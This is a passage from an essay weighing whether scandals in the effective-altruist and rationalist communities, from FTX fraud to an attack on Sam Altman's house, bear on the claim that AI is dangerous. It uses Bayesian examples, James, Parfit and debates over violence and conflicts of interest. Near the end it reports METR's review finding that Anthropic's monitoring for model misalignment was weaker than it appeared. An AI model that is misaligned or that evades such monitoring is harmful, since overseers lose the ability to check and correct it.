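People often put the charge of faulty reasoning more bluntly, telling someone that she fears AI only because she fell in with rationalists. Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) says he believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains and justifies the belief. Similarly, falling in with rationalists might have caused someone's fear of AI by exposing her to good arguments.

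The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford in 1961 when he could have gone to Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and having gone there was no reason to think the distinction sound.

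Roger White argues that discoveries like Cohen's are worrying only because they draw attention to something else, such as disagreement among intelligent people. If he is right, someone who learns that she would have dismissed AI risk had she studied elsewhere learns little she couldn't have gathered from the existence of well-informed sceptics.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) imagines an experiment in which volunteers watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters later tell one volunteer that the video contained hidden cues for half of the group. The cues made those people read the data as supporting pet therapy, and the experimenters can't tell her which half she was in. She can't reply that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been in the unaffected half.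 One of the experimenters could dismiss the same worry about herself, because she has no particular reason to think that anyone has tampered with her.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. The mere possibility of a bad influence isn't enough, or nobody could believe anything. By that standard, someone who would not have feared AI if she had never moved to Berkeley has little reason to revise her belief, unless she has reason to think that living in Berkeley makes people worse at judging AI. The scandals could give her one if they showed that the local habits of thought regularly mislead people on questions of that kind, but not if they showed only that men with power over jobs took advantage of it.

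### A worked example

Suppose someone is 70% confident that the community's method of reasoning about AI is sound. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if the method is sound and 5% if it is not, since 5% is what she would believe without the method. Her overall estimate is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 5%, or 22.5%.

Then a scandal breaks. She thinks a community with an unsound method had a 0.4 chance of producing such a scandal, and one with a sound method had a 0.2 chance. Her new credence that the method is sound is

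(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.14 / 0.26 ≈ 0.54

and her estimate of the risk falls to about 18.5%. How far it falls depends on how much more likely she thinks a scandal is when the method is unsound:

| How many times likelier a scandal is if the method is unsound | Credence that the method is sound | Estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no link) | 0.70 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 18.5% |
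| 5 | 0.32 | 13.0% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 9.7% |

A second scandal of the same strength, if it were separate evidence, would take her from 18.5% to about 14%.

Even if she became certain that the method was worthless, her estimate could only fall to 5%. Most people would call a 5% chance of catastrophe non-negligible, so in this example the catastrophe claim survives even if the method is discredited. That result depends on the 5% having a separate basis, such as the judgment of AI researchers outside the community. For someone who would put the risk at one in a million without the community's arguments, discrediting the method would remove nearly all of the case for concern. Inventing inputs like these is one of the habits under suspicion, so the example is useful only for showing which inputs matter.

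### Whether the same habits were at work

How strongly a scandal suggests that a community's reasoning is faulty depends heavily on whether the offenders were applying that reasoning or ignoring it. Matthews wrote that Bankman-Fried seemed to have done wrong "precisely because he believed in utilitarianism and effective altruism". The essay *FTX* likewise claims in its subtitle that he "embodies the hardcore ideals of EA". William MacAskill thought that anyone involved in fraud had abandoned those ideals, and Bankman-Fried's private remark that much of his ethical talk was a front fits that reading better. If he was faking, the fraud shows that the movement was bad at detecting insincerity, but it shows hardly anything about the movement's reasoning.

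He may also have used the method badly. An honest calculation of the expected value of taking customers' money would have included the chance of collapse and the damage to every cause he supported, and should have led a careful effective altruist to leave the money alone. Matthews notes that dozens of worthwhile organisations with no part in the crimes lost funding and suffered serious harm to their reputations.

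Critics can answer that a method should be judged by how it works when real people use it. Someone who makes up the inputs to his own calculation can get whatever answer he hopes for. That is a serious criticism of numerical estimates of AI risk too, because a researcher who already expects disaster can choose pessimistic inputs without noticing.

But people have also used these habits to do a lot of good. GiveWell calculates how many lives a donation will save and recommends charities accordingly, even when a donor's instincts favour something closer to home. By its own estimate, the donations it directed to four charities in 2021 saved 57,000 lives. Anyone who judges the method by its results has to count those lives as well as FTX. The comparison helps less with AI, because GiveWell can use evidence from field trials of malaria nets, and superintelligence can't be tested that way.

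A method that failed Bankman-Fried might still work for AI, since running an exchange takes honest books and close supervision, while forecasting what AI will do takes an understanding of how AI systems learn. Neither Matthews nor Brennan offers evidence on how well bad judgment in one job predicts bad judgment in the other. Overconfidence is the fault most likely to carry over from one to the other, and Matthews accuses Bankman-Fried of "extreme hubris". Yet the staff of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered large prizes to anyone who could change their minds about AI, which overconfident people don't usually do.

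Zizian decision theory has more in common with the case for AI risk, because both involve long abstract arguments that ordinary people would reject. But the two arguments have different premises, and the Zizians' theory persuaded very few rationalists. People who habitually take strange arguments seriously will reach some terrible conclusions if the arguments are bad. They still have to examine the AI argument to find out whether it is a bad one.

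The community's successes are also evidence about its method. Brennan says that rationalists were among the first to warn about the threat from AI, and that they reached correct views about COVID-19 while many others were still saying that masks didn't work. These successes came from the habits that critics complain about, such as trusting an argument over common sense and the experts. In the worked example, if such early foresight is twice as likely when the method is sound, it exactly offsets the evidence from the scandal and brings the estimate back up to 22.5%. Brennan thinks that anyone who wants better results than other people has to do something different from them, and that this is often risky. Such a method might produce both more successes and more disasters than ordinary caution does, in which case neither "sound" nor "unsound" describes it adequately.

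Brennan is a member of the community and mentions its successes in passing, without counting its failed predictions. A group that makes many unusual forecasts will get some of them right by luck. But events settled these questions, so the community wasn't judging its own work, unlike Horowitz's pilot. Duncan's distinction between how powerful AI becomes and what it does applies here too, so the record supports the early steps of the argument for catastrophe better than the later ones. Still, the record is about AI, so it is more relevant to the next AI forecast than FTX's accounts or the talk of demons at Leverage.

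## The view that a worldview which leads to reckless acts is probably wrong

Some critics of AI risk advocates argue that a set of beliefs which can lead people to commit fraud or throw petrol bombs probably contains a mistake, even if nobody can identify it. In their view, if a person reasons flawlessly from her beliefs and ends up planning something monstrous, the fault is probably in the beliefs.

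Some of these critics attack the worldview that guides advocates' actions, which combines maximizing expected value with concern for the far future. Others attack the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. The argument works much better against the worldview than against the claim about AI.

### Judging beliefs by their fruits

A worldview is partly a tool for deciding how to act, so people can judge it by its results. If ships that follow a certain chart keep running aground, a captain should stop using it even before anyone finds the error. Most people are also surer that stealing customers' deposits is wrong than they are of any general theory of ethics, so if a theory approves of the theft, it makes sense for them to reject the theory. Outsiders who can't follow a long argument about AI can still see how its believers behave.

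The American psychologist and philosopher William James gave this kind of test its best-known defence. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), he told writers who dismissed saints and prophets as ill, such as those who attributed St Paul's vision to epilepsy, that the cause of a belief doesn't settle its worth. George Fox, who founded the Quakers, once walked shoeless through Lichfield in winter, shouting about blood in the streets, yet James thought it impossible to overpraise the religion Fox started. "By their fruits ye shall know them, not by their roots", James wrote. By that standard, the FTX fraud might bear on whether the case for prioritizing AI risk is sound, but the rationalists' songs about extinction don't.

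Later in *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, James extended the test from conduct to doctrine. The beliefs behind a religious way of life gain or lose credit depending on whether that way of life proves to be a good one. He thought people had always given up gods for this kind of reason. A god who demanded bloody sacrifices once impressed worshippers by his cruelty, but by James's time nobody would have taken such a god seriously, whatever the historical evidence.

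James saw the obvious objection, which is that if a god who wants sacrifices exists, sacrificing to him is reasonable, so anyone who condemns it has assumed that he doesn't exist. Likewise, shutting down the AI industry is reckless if the danger is imaginary and prudent if it is large, so a critic who calls it reckless has already taken a view about how dangerous AI is.

James argued that people's moral sense comes from long experience and can fairly rule out some gods. This works for gods because worshippers expect a god to deserve worship, so a vile command is a reason to doubt that such a god gave it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to superintelligence, because the people who fear it don't expect it to be good. James also observed that people test opinions in the natural sciences by logic and experiment, and that standard fits most of the claim about AI catastrophe, since it concerns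 how machines will behave.

James wanted people to judge a religion's fruits "on the whole", which means counting the good ones and asking what caused the bad ones. He blamed most religious persecution on hatred of outsiders: "Piety is the mask, the inner force is tribal instinct." A defender of effective altruism might likewise say that greed was the inner force at FTX. But any movement could make this excuse, and James still counted fanaticism against religion. He described fanaticism as loyalty carried to an extreme in minds with room for only one kind of devotion. The nearest equivalent among AI risk advocates would be someone who has stopped caring about anything except AI.

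### Torres's case against effective altruism

Émile Torres, an intellectual historian, believes that EA's teachings cause harm. Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023) presents Torres as a prominent critic who finds "worrying dystopian tendencies" in both. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), published ten days after Coxon's resignation, Torres calls EA a dangerous cult that "produced" Bankman-Fried. Torres also recalls strongly disagreeing in 2019 with a colleague who called EA "the devil", then agreeing within months.

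The charge rests partly on earning to give, the career advice that William MacAskill gave Bankman-Fried. MacAskill's academic writing discussed working for what he called "immoral organizations", where someone might earn more to donate. Torres takes this to mean that personal integrity doesn't matter as long as the overall consequences are good. If Torres is right, the fraud took the movement's own advice further.

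Torres also cites an $18.5 million estate in Oxfordshire that Effective Ventures bought. According to *The New Yorker*, the movement's thinking was that such spending could be worthwhile if it helped to recruit the next Bankman-Fried. Torres mainly alleges hypocrisy, since leading members advertised how modestly they lived. But the example also illustrates a weakness in expected-value reasoning, which can make almost any cost look worthwhile for a small chance of a huge benefit.

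The problem gets worse when the benefit is the whole future. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion future people has an expected value of 1,000 lives. Someone who accepted that calculation without limits could justify a lie, or even a death, by claiming that it made extinction very slightly less likely. Crary worries about this reasoning, which she compares to that of twentieth-century dictators, and she credits Torres with stressing the danger.

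This is a serious objection to maximizing expected value without limits, but a weaker explanation of what happened at FTX. Taking a lawful job one dislikes in order to give money away is very different from taking other people's money, and the movement had published warnings against dishonesty before the fraud. The objection also doesn't weaken the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### The argument from violence

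The attack on Altman's house in April 2026 prompted a harsher version of the charge. Within days, the technology investor Garry Tan called the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026).

The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* asked why anyone who believes AI is about to kill everyone would stop at writing op-eds. It argued that, on a utilitarian view, a larger harm justifies a more extreme response, and no harm is larger than extinction, so the movement has "no logical ceiling on justified action". The newsletter accepted that advocates seemed sincere when they condemned the attack, but asked what they would recommend if persuasion and democracy failed.

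People who press this point online often run together an argument about sincerity and an argument about truth:

- **Sincerity:** anyone who really believed that AI companies were about to kill everyone would use violence against them. The advocates don't, so they don't really believe it.
- **Truth:** if the companies really were about to kill everyone, violence against them would be right. It isn't right, so they aren't about to.

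Even if the argument about sincerity were sound, it would show only that the advocates were insincere, and AI might still be dangerous. Some critics dismiss the warning because its advocates are peaceful, and also dismiss it when one of them commits an attack. Peacefulness and violence can't both be evidence that AI is safe, because if news of an attack should make someone less confident in the catastrophe claim, a year without attacks should make them more confident in it.

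Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, ridicules the argument about truth as an appeal to consequences. He pretends to believe that the laws of physics prevent a fact from being true if it could be used to argue for violence. This refutes the crude version, in which a belief must be false because it might inspire violence. The version above is logically valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise, and most replies reject the premise that the danger would make violence right.

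#### Violence would not work

Yudkowsky's main reply is that attacks on individuals can't stop AI. If the head of one company changed his mind, the company would replace him. If one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips. Shutting down 5% of research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, he argues, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies because her child has cancer, which wouldn't cure the child however sure she was of the diagnosis.

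He also says that violent movements lose public sympathy and then fail. The evidence for this is mixed. One reader commenting on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a 0.19 fall to a 0.12 rise. Another reader objected that such experiments miss the effect of intimidation. The experiments suggest that violence gains little public support, but they can't establish whether it ever gets results.

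Another difficulty is that this reply depends on the facts. Some people asked whether terrorism would be worth it if it did work. Yudkowsky said he hadn't claimed it would be, and pointed to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

#### Some acts are off limits

A side constraint is a moral rule that limits what someone may do to achieve any goal, however good. A woman with kidney failure may be certain that she will die without a transplant, yet she doesn't drug a stranger and take his kidney, and nobody infers from this that she doubts her diagnosis. Most people accept such constraints, so they can come to believe that AI is extremely dangerous without gaining a reason to kill anyone.

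But many people who accept such constraints think the constraints no longer apply when the stakes are high enough, and it is hard to think of higher stakes than extinction. Someone who holds that view still has to answer the argument in The Dossier.

#### People who think they should kill are usually wrong

The older essay gives part of the missing answer. It argues that people are bad at judging when a terrible act would serve the greater good, because power and anger distort their judgment. Suppose one in every 1,000 people who decided they must kill someone to save many others was right. A person who reaches the same decision should put his chance of being right at about one in 1,000, however convincing his plan seems, just as Christensen's drugged volunteer should distrust his feeling of certainty.

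This reply doesn't rule out force by governments, and Yudkowsky would have them threaten airstrikes on rogue data centres, even in nuclear-armed North Korea. He distinguishes this from terrorism because the target knows the rule in advance and can avoid the strike by obeying it. The distinction is real, but such a threat could start a war. Whether that risk would be acceptable depends on the factual question of how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone.

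Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, says advocates act as though the danger is urgent but don't call for lawless violence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, says nearly all the major voices on his side have condemned violence for years. He admits it will get harder to convey how dire he thinks the situation is without encouraging threats.

These replies are less reassuring about smaller wrongs. A lie to a donor or a regulator is easy to tell, may well work and might never be discovered. An advocate who rejects violence because it would backfire has given no reason to reject a lie that wouldn't. Critics therefore have a stronger case when they ask whether the worldview permits deception than when they ask why its believers don't resort to violence.

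### What exactly has gone wrong

Suppose that someone does commit a terrible act in the name of preventing an AI catastrophe. An observer who is sure that it was wrong could draw any of four conclusions:

- The facts are wrong. AI isn't dangerous enough to create the emergency that he thought he was responding to.
- The ethics is wrong. The danger is real, but it doesn't entitle anyone to act like this.
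- The ethics is right but dangerous to follow directly. Good outcomes are what matter in the end, but people who calculate case by case bring about worse ones than people who stick to ordinary rules.
- He misapplied the ethics. He left out obvious costs, or used a theory as an excuse for something he already wanted to do.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit carefully defended the idea that a correct ethics could be dangerous to follow, though it sounds like special pleading. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he discusses consequentialism, the family of theories that give everyone the single ultimate aim of making outcomes as good as possible. He called people who always try to do this "pure do-gooders", and thought that a world full of them would probably go worse than one in which people had other motives. Much of people's happiness comes from loving particular people and from absorbing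 work, and pure do-gooders would have little time for either.

They would also deceive themselves. Parfit wrote that "if we want someone to be dead, it is easy to believe, falsely", that the death would be for the best. So it would be better if people were strongly disposed not to kill, even when they thought killing would help.

Parfit called a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well as a result. He didn't think this made consequentialism false, because consequentialism itself implies that people should have motives that lead to better results than those of a pure do-gooder. A doctor can believe that patients' health is what matters and still follow a checklist instead of working out each dose from first principles.

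Parfit illustrated the point by imagining that Satan exists and makes belief in the best moral theory, whichever it is, have terrible effects. If the best theory forbids deceit, Satan makes its believers more deceitful. People might then be better off not believing the theory, but it would still be the best one. Parfit allowed that bad effects might refute a theory if they came from people acting as it required.

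That distinction applies to Bankman-Fried. If an honest calculation would have favored leaving his customers' money alone, the fraud suggests that his ethics was dangerous to follow, or that he misapplied it. The coin flip counts against the ethics itself, because maximizing expected value without limits requires taking it.

#### Limits of Parfit's defence

Parfit thought the disposition against killing should give way when someone believes that killing would make the outcome "very much better", and a person who expects human extinction may believe that. His defence therefore doesn't provide the ceiling that The Dossier asked for, unless people also distrust that belief for the reasons Yudkowsky gives.

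Other philosophers doubt that a consequentialist can adopt ordinary moral rules so easily. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) argues against Parfit that such theories face a serious problem, and its abstract says that consequentialists can't straightforwardly adopt non-consequentialists' decision procedures. One reason for doubt is that a person who keeps promises only because it usually has good consequences may start looking for occasions when it doesn't.

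The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted that consequentialism might recommend that only an enlightened few believe it, and that they keep this quiet. Bernard Williams mocked the idea as "Government House" ethics, after the way colonial rulers treated the people they governed. If outsiders suspected that AI risk advocates preached honesty in public but privately treated it as optional, they would have good reason to discount what the advocates said.

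John Rawls held that an acceptable moral theory must be one that everyone can openly acknowledge. Parfit conceded that if morality is something people construct together, a theory that has to be kept hidden fails this test, and he left the question open. But the test applies only to moral theories. That AI is dangerous is a factual claim, and it might be true even if nobody could safely believe it.

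### Sharing the blame between the facts and the ethics

Probability offers a way to divide the blame when it isn't clear which belief is at fault. Suppose that someone has a credence of 0.5 in an alarming set of facts about AI and 0.3 in a maximizing ethic, and that neither belief affects the other. If both were true, it would be permissible to kill a certain executive. She is sure that it isn't, so she concludes that they can't both be true. She crosses out that combination and divides each of the others by 0.85, the total that remains:

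| Combination | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Facts true, ethic true | 0.15 | 0 |
| Facts true, ethic false | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Facts false, ethic true | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Facts false, ethic false | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Her credence in the facts falls from 0.5 to about 0.41, a loss of less than a fifth. Her credence in the ethic, which she doubted more to begin with, falls from 0.3 to about 0.18, a loss of about two-fifths.

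If *f* is her credence in the facts and *e* her credence in the ethic, the new credence in the facts is

f(1 − e) / (1 − fe)

Someone who assigned the ethic a probability of only 0.05 would lower her probability for the factual claims from 0.5 to 0.49. A devoted maximizer who assigned the ethic 0.9 would lower hers from 0.5 to 0.09.

The case for killing also needs a third belief, that the killing would work. If she gives that a credence of 0.1, independent of the rest, the probability that all three beliefs are true is only 0.015. Ruling out that combination leaves her credence in the facts at 0.49 and in the ethic at 0.29. Yudkowsky's claim that violence wouldn't work therefore helps explain why she can keep most of her confidence in both the facts and the ethic, since the belief that it would work was already the least plausible of the three.

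#### Can a moral judgment tell anyone about machines?

The devoted maximizer's result looks absurd because she has become almost certain that AI is safe by thinking about murder, without learning anything about AI. Her arithmetic is correct, so the problem must be in her inputs, particularly in how she became so sure that the killing would be wrong.

She may be sure that the killing would be wrong even if AI were as dangerous as the advocates say. In that case she knows that the ethic is false, because it approves of the killing in those circumstances. She should lower her credence in the ethic to zero and keep her credence in the factual claims at 0.5.

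Or her only reason for thinking that the killing would be wrong may be that she doubts AI is dangerous. Then she can't be sure that it would be wrong until she has settled whether AI is dangerous, and it would be circular to use her moral certainty to settle that question.

The figure of 0.41 is right when her certainty comes from a source that already takes the facts into account. Suppose a wise friend who had seen all the evidence about AI told her that the killing would be wrong but refused to explain why. The friend might know that the danger was small or that the ethic was mistaken, so she should become less confident both that the danger is large and that the ethic is right. Most people, however, would feel horror at murder whatever they had heard about AI, so that horror is strong evidence against an ethic that permits the murder but hardly any evidence about how dangerous AI is.

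### What "reliably produces" would require

Torres and Tan both claim that the outlook causes harm, not just that the two occur together. To support this claim, critics would need to show that believers commit misconduct at a higher rate than similar people who don't share their beliefs. They would also need evidence that the wrongdoers acted on the outlook, and ideally that its most committed followers did wrong more often than less committed ones.

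There is little evidence about motives. The FTX evidence is mixed, and only the attack on Altman's house has a clear link to fear of AI, if the prosecutors are right. In the *Politico* poll, 17% of Americans, which would be around 45 million adults, called it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. People don't always live by what they tell pollsters, but if the belief by itself drove people to violence, there would have been far more than a handful of attacks.

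People can also turn to violence over AI without believing that it threatens human extinction. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that a few days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre project. A note at the scene read "no data centers".

Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* makes a more modest claim than Tan does, arguing that fear of the end times can push people into acts they might otherwise avoid. It says that worries about AI are leading "a select few" to violence. It cites Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who justified nearly 20 years of bombings by the disaster he thought technology would bring. Yudkowsky replies that leaders should ask their followers to behave, but that this won't always work, given how common mental illness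 is in any population.

An outlook can raise the risk of serious crime without reliably leading people to commit it. Suppose that 10,000 people hold an outlook and five of them commit serious crimes, when two would be normal for a similar group. The outlook may have contributed to the three extra cases, but the other 9,995 people committed no serious crimes. Doctors would worry about a medicine that killed three patients in 10,000 and would look for ways to tell which patients were vulnerable, but nobody would say that it reliably killed people.

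A handful of people ran the fraud that cost FTX's customers about $8 billion, so counting offenders understates the damage an outlook might do. Critics could reasonably conclude that maximizing expected value is too dangerous to teach without firm rules against lying and killing, even if most people who learned it never hurt anyone.

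## The view that the danger may be real but others should handle it

People who reject the advocates' outlook can still share their fear of AI. Some critics think the misconduct, together with EA's close ties to AI companies, is a reason to keep the advocates from having much power, money or influence over AI policy. They treat the danger as a separate question. If AI might kill everyone, it matters even more who is in charge of preventing that.

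### Trusting a warning and delegating power

If a burglar finds a fire in the house he is robbing and calls the fire brigade, the firefighters should come, even though nobody would ask him to look after the house keys. A false alarm would only mean a short drive, and the firefighters can see for themselves whether the house is burning.

A warning that other people can check requires little trust in the person who gives it, but giving that person power requires much more, because they will make many decisions that nobody checks. A grantmaker chooses which researchers to fund, and a safety manager at an AI company decides whether a worrying test result should delay a product. If outsiders can't see the reasons for these decisions, they have to rely on the character of the person making them.

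Judging whether someone is fit for power takes different evidence from judging a warning. It helps to know how they have treated people who depended on them, and whether they kept their promises when that was hard. Bankman-Fried's fraud, for example, is strong evidence that he should not be trusted with other people's money.

A simple formula shows how much trust a job requires. Let *t* be the chance that a person will use power well, *B* the benefit if he does and *L* the loss if he doesn't. Giving him the job is better than leaving it undone if

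t > L / (B + L)

If the benefit is 10 and the loss is 30, he needs to be at least 75% likely to use the power well. If auditors would catch most abuses early, cutting the loss to 4, but would also slow him down, cutting the benefit to 8, he needs to be only 33% likely to use it well.

A greater danger increases both the benefit of good management and the harm that a bad manager can do. If both double, the required trust stays at 75%, so the greater danger is not a reason to be less choosy about who handles it.

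Some leading effective altruists have reached a similar conclusion about their own movement. MacAskill wrote in *William MacAskill's Shortform* that he had become more wary of EA's "high-trust culture". He wanted strong governance, on the principle of "trust but verify", so that people could rely less on judging the character of an organisation's leaders.

### Who should take over

Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, wants ordinary safety experts in charge. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026), Greenwood imagines that the United States had treated drones the way it treats AI. It would have paid recent graduates and bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and flying drones into people, instead of paying aviation engineers to study collisions with airliners. These researchers would share houses and go to parties with employees of the companies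 they were supposed to check. The companies would then propose to regulate themselves as a group, with the same researchers overseeing them. Meanwhile, real drones would keep falling on people's heads.

The dogs show that Greenwood finds the extinction scenario ridiculous. But the argument about regulators doesn't depend on that, since someone terrified of superintelligence would also want inspectors who weren't friends with the people they inspected.

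Aviation also offers some evidence on how well ordinary regulators could manage AI. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (2024), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that the Federal Aviation Administration already had the power to govern AI in air traffic control and on board aircraft. The agency would need to update its rules on matters such as software testing and pilot licensing, and it would need in-house AI expertise, which CSET described as a challenge across the federal government. So Greenwood's experts could probably handle AI in a cockpit, but they would need help with a general-purpose system that might be used anywhere. Some of the people best able to help come from the circles that Greenwood wants to keep out.

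The blogger Venkatesh Rao has known the rationalists for nearly 20 years, counts many of them as friends, and thinks their integrity equals or exceeds his own. He sums up his complaint in *EA Safety* (2026) by saying that EA promises to solve AI safety and "now we have two problems". He uses "EA formation" to mean a network that includes philanthropists, rationalists, AI safety researchers and parts of the AI industry. He says its members are good at expressing doubt within a model, for instance by being 60% confident instead of 80%, but much worse at doubting the model itself, including its assumptions about which futures matter and who is entitled to set priorities for everyone else. He wants other institutions to keep the network's growing power in check.

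In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) accepts the danger but doubts that EA can do much about it. He argues that EA has become entangled with the AI companies and is too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has a related fear about utilitarians who work at those companies. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) writes that they imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and "might risk human extinction to achieve it". If he is right about even a few senior people, they could fully accept the warning about AI and still be the wrong people to act on it.

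Hendrycks's organisation also led a campaign against Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the company's shares began trading in November 2026, calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". It accuses the company of racing to build the technology it warns about, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, but doesn't mention fraud or abuse. More than 1,000 people have signed the statement, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. They include Steven Pinker, who calls most AI doom scenarios preposterous, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned of such a scenario for years. Pinker and Soares can agree that Anthropic shouldn't have so much power without agreeing about how dangerous AI is.

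### EA's ties to the AI companies

A conflict of interest arises when someone could gain personally by neglecting a duty. Having one isn't misconduct, and many honest people do. But it makes good character more important, because it gives the person a reason to decide badly.

Some people inside the AI safety community say that EA's most harmful act was becoming a major early source of money and talent for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies now racing to build superintelligence, not anything involving Bankman-Fried. The scholarly chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* describes a similar tension between making AI safer and advancing it through the leading laboratories. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that even a warning about the danger, Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

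The personal ties are closest at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and led the latest revision of the company's safety policy. In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* People also move directly from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

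The sums involved are now enormous. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put these pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had donated in its entire history. The company went public in November at $1.5 trillion, which would make the pledges worth about $150 billion if the founders' stakes hadn't changed. Anthropic itself has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. An employee said in a LessWrong comment on Carlsmith's move that early staff could also give away up to half their equity and have the company add three times as much.

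Much of this money may go to malaria nets, but some will probably go to the non-profits that judge whether Anthropic is safe. Anthropic's policy recommends review by outside bodies with no financial interest in the company, yet Karnofsky has acknowledged that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for such reviewers. Even without being threatened, an organisation that expects next year's budget to come from Anthropic shareholders can easily find reasons to soften a report that might hurt the share price.

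Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal doesn't prove this, because a funder with no ties to Anthropic might also think that campaigning for a pause is a poor use of money. Conflicts of interest are a problem partly because outsiders can't easily distinguish a biased decision from an honest one that happens to suit the donor.

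### The case against shutting them out

Defenders reply that for years hardly anyone else was doing the work. In a discussion of *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a 2022 guide from the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, a reader asked why only 300 people were working on AI safety after it had been near the top of EA's agenda for most of a decade. The guide's author answered that the count left out people who wrote about the subject or were still training for it. The field has grown a great deal since, but many of its most experienced people must come from that small group, so a government that refused to hire anyone with ties to EA would lose much of the available expertise.

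The early advocates also can't have been protecting share prices. Alexander points out that the company leaders now warning about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. That is good evidence that they meant what they said, but weaker evidence about how they will behave now that they own billions of dollars in shares.

People who want to replace the advocates often have interests of their own. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin of River AI, whose AI companies might gain if customers thought less of Anthropic. The officials who attacked EA in September were part of an administration that had been fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models. *The AI safety movement needs normies* warns that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and "radicalized individuals"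 are already filling the space that the safety community left by working behind the scenes. Excluding effective altruists wouldn't necessarily put Greenwood's engineers in charge.

A ban on effective altruists would also be hard to enforce. EA has no formal membership, and Rao says its boundaries are so porous that arguments about who belongs quickly become "scholastic". The journalist Alex Shultz, who dislikes the movement, suspects that some of Anthropic's newly rich employees are effective altruists "hiding in plain sight" (Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*). Punishing people for the label would give more of them a reason to hide it. A rule about who owns shares or takes donations is easier to enforce, because anyone with access to the accounts can check.

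Defenders answer the charge that EA helped create the companies by arguing that someone would have built powerful AI anyway. They say that without people who worried about safety, the leading laboratories would have had weaker safety teams and executives who cared less. Critics think the extra money and talent sped up the race. Nobody can test what would have happened otherwise, and people whose careers depend on the answer aren't the best judges of it.

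### Arrangements that need less trust

Most of these disputes are about character and motives, which outsiders can't observe directly. Several arrangements make character matter less, and all of them already exist in some form.

Outside audits let someone other than the company examine the evidence. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Readers still have to trust METR about those examples, but they no longer have to take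 Anthropic's word for everything. An audit also needs someone with the power to act on it, and legal authority may not be enough. OpenAI's old board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but he was back within five days.

When a source discloses its funding, readers can consider what might bias it and decide how much to believe. Transformer's article about Anthropic's donors says that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder. The editors later added that Longview Philanthropy, another donor the article discussed, had given money to Transformer's publisher. Even with these disclosures, the publication still depends on the money.

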